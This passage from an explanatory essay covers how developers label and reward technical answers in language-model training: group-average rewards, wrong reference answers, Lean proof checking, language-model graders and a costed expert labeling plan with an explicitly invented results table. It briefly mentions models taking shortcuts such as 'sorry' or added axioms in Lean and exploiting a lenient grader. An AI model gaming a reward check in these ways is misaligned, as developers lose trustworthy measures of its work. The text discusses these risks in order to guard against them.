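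Defenders of the Standard View could accept all this and reply that their view concerns only what justifies a theorem. The two positions bear on different labels. A formal proof of the right statement is enough to label a theorem "proved", but a developer who also wants a model to write proofs that people can learn from needs a separate label.

### Training without raters

Developers can avoid many human labels by training on answers that a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times. A program compares the final answers with a reference answer, runs code against tests, or checks proofs with the proof checker Lean. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. In one common method, the weight of each attempt depends on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of eight attempts receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the average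 is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

Raters cannot disagree about these attempts because they never grade them, but the reference answers, tests and formal statements can still contain human mistakes. A wrong reference answer does the most harm when some of the attempts match it. For example, the question about colouring the corners of a square had a reference answer of 24, although the correct answer to the question as written was 21. If six attempts give 21 and two give 24, training pushes the model towards the mistake. If all eight give 21, they all earn 0, so none differs from the average and the question has no effect on training.

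Lean gives a stricter reward because it checks every step as well as the conclusion, but developers still have to block shortcuts. For example, Wang and colleagues reject proofs that add their own axioms or use "sorry", a command that makes Lean accept a step without proof.

People may also have to write the formal statements. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proved 28.7 percent of the experts' formal statements within eight attempts. When it had to write the formal statement itself, it succeeded for only 11.2 percent of theorems. The second figure may be somewhat too low, because the program can fail to prove that two statements are equivalent even when they are.

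A program cannot settle many technical judgements, such as whether a student's proof may skip a step, whether an experiment supports its conclusion, or which of two correct explanations would help a beginner more. Tests for code cover only the cases their author thought of, and they do not measure whether another programmer could maintain the code.

For judgements like these, developers often use another language model as the grader. Wang and colleagues did this for proofs in ordinary language. On a sample that experts also graded, the grader's scores were about 7 to 11 percent higher than the experts', but both sets of scores put the tested models in the same order. Such a grader may be good enough to compare models, but a model trained with its scores as the reward could learn to exploit its leniency.

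### A labeling plan for 1,000 technical answers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers from a language model, each to a different question. Half end in a number or formula that a program can check, and half are written arguments, such as proofs and scientific explanations. The developer first has two experts grade 40 other answers, then uses their disagreements to improve the marking scheme.

For the 500 short answers, the main risk is a wrong reference answer. The developer runs several other models on the same questions. On 30 questions, at least two of them agree on an answer that differs from the reference. Without seeing the author's solutions, an expert works out the answers to these 30 questions and to 60 chosen at random from the other 470. The developer needs the random 60 because the models may share the author's mistake or fail to agree on the right answer.

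One expert in the topic grades each of the 500 written arguments as correct, incorrect or containing a gap that might be repairable. The expert also scores clarity separately, lists every flaw they notice, even if they consider it harmless, and records any citation they could not check.

A second expert then grades 150 of the written arguments, chosen at random, without seeing the first expert's verdicts. The second expert also grades every answer where the first reported a repairable gap or an unchecked citation. If there are 60 of these and 18 are already in the random sample, the total is 192. The agreement rate should come only from the random 150, because the extra 42 are unusually difficult.

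When two experts disagree, the developer keeps both original labels and shows each expert the other's reasons. If an expert then changes their verdict, they had overlooked a flaw or did not know a theorem. If neither expert does, they have different thresholds for calling content accurate.

Finally, a third expert, preferably from a neighbouring field, regrades 50 answers on which the first two agreed. This expert records a verdict before seeing a list of possible errors written by an AI system. The developer could then publish a table like this one, with invented results:

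| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Same verdict before discussion, random sample | 129 of 150 (86%) |
| Disagreements caused by an oversight | 12 |
| Disagreements caused by missing knowledge | 3 |
| Disagreements caused by different thresholds | 6 |
| Agreed verdicts that proved wrong | 2 of 50 |
| Wrong reference answers in the random check | 3 of 60 |

The developer should also publish the full counts for each pair of verdicts, so that readers can calculate kappa or another coefficient, and report the uncertainty caused by small samples. If 3 of 60 checked reference answers are wrong, the true error rate among the 470 questions could be from about 1 to 14 percent. To compare models that score above 90 percent, a developer would have to check many more answers.

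The results also help estimate how many unchecked labels are wrong. In about half of the 12 oversights, the first expert would have missed the error. That is 6 of 150, or 4 percent, so about 12 of the 308 written arguments with only one grade probably have a wrong label for this reason. Errors that both experts would miss add to this number.

The plan requires 832 expert checks, not counting the pilot and the discussions. Grading every answer twice would take 2,000 checks and still would not reveal errors that both graders make.

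Some labels should stay unresolved. Suppose the experts still disagree about 14 of the 192 double-graded arguments after discussion, including the six in the random sample. A majority vote would hide the disagreement without settling it, so the developer can instead store both verdicts with the reason for each, and leave these arguments out of any training that rewards correctness.

The 14 answers without a settled label also need care when the developer tests a model as a judge. If the model matches 160 of the 178 settled labels, it scores 90 percent. If the developer forced a single verdict on each of the 14 and counted them too, the score could be anywhere from 83 to 91 percent, depending on the verdicts chosen.
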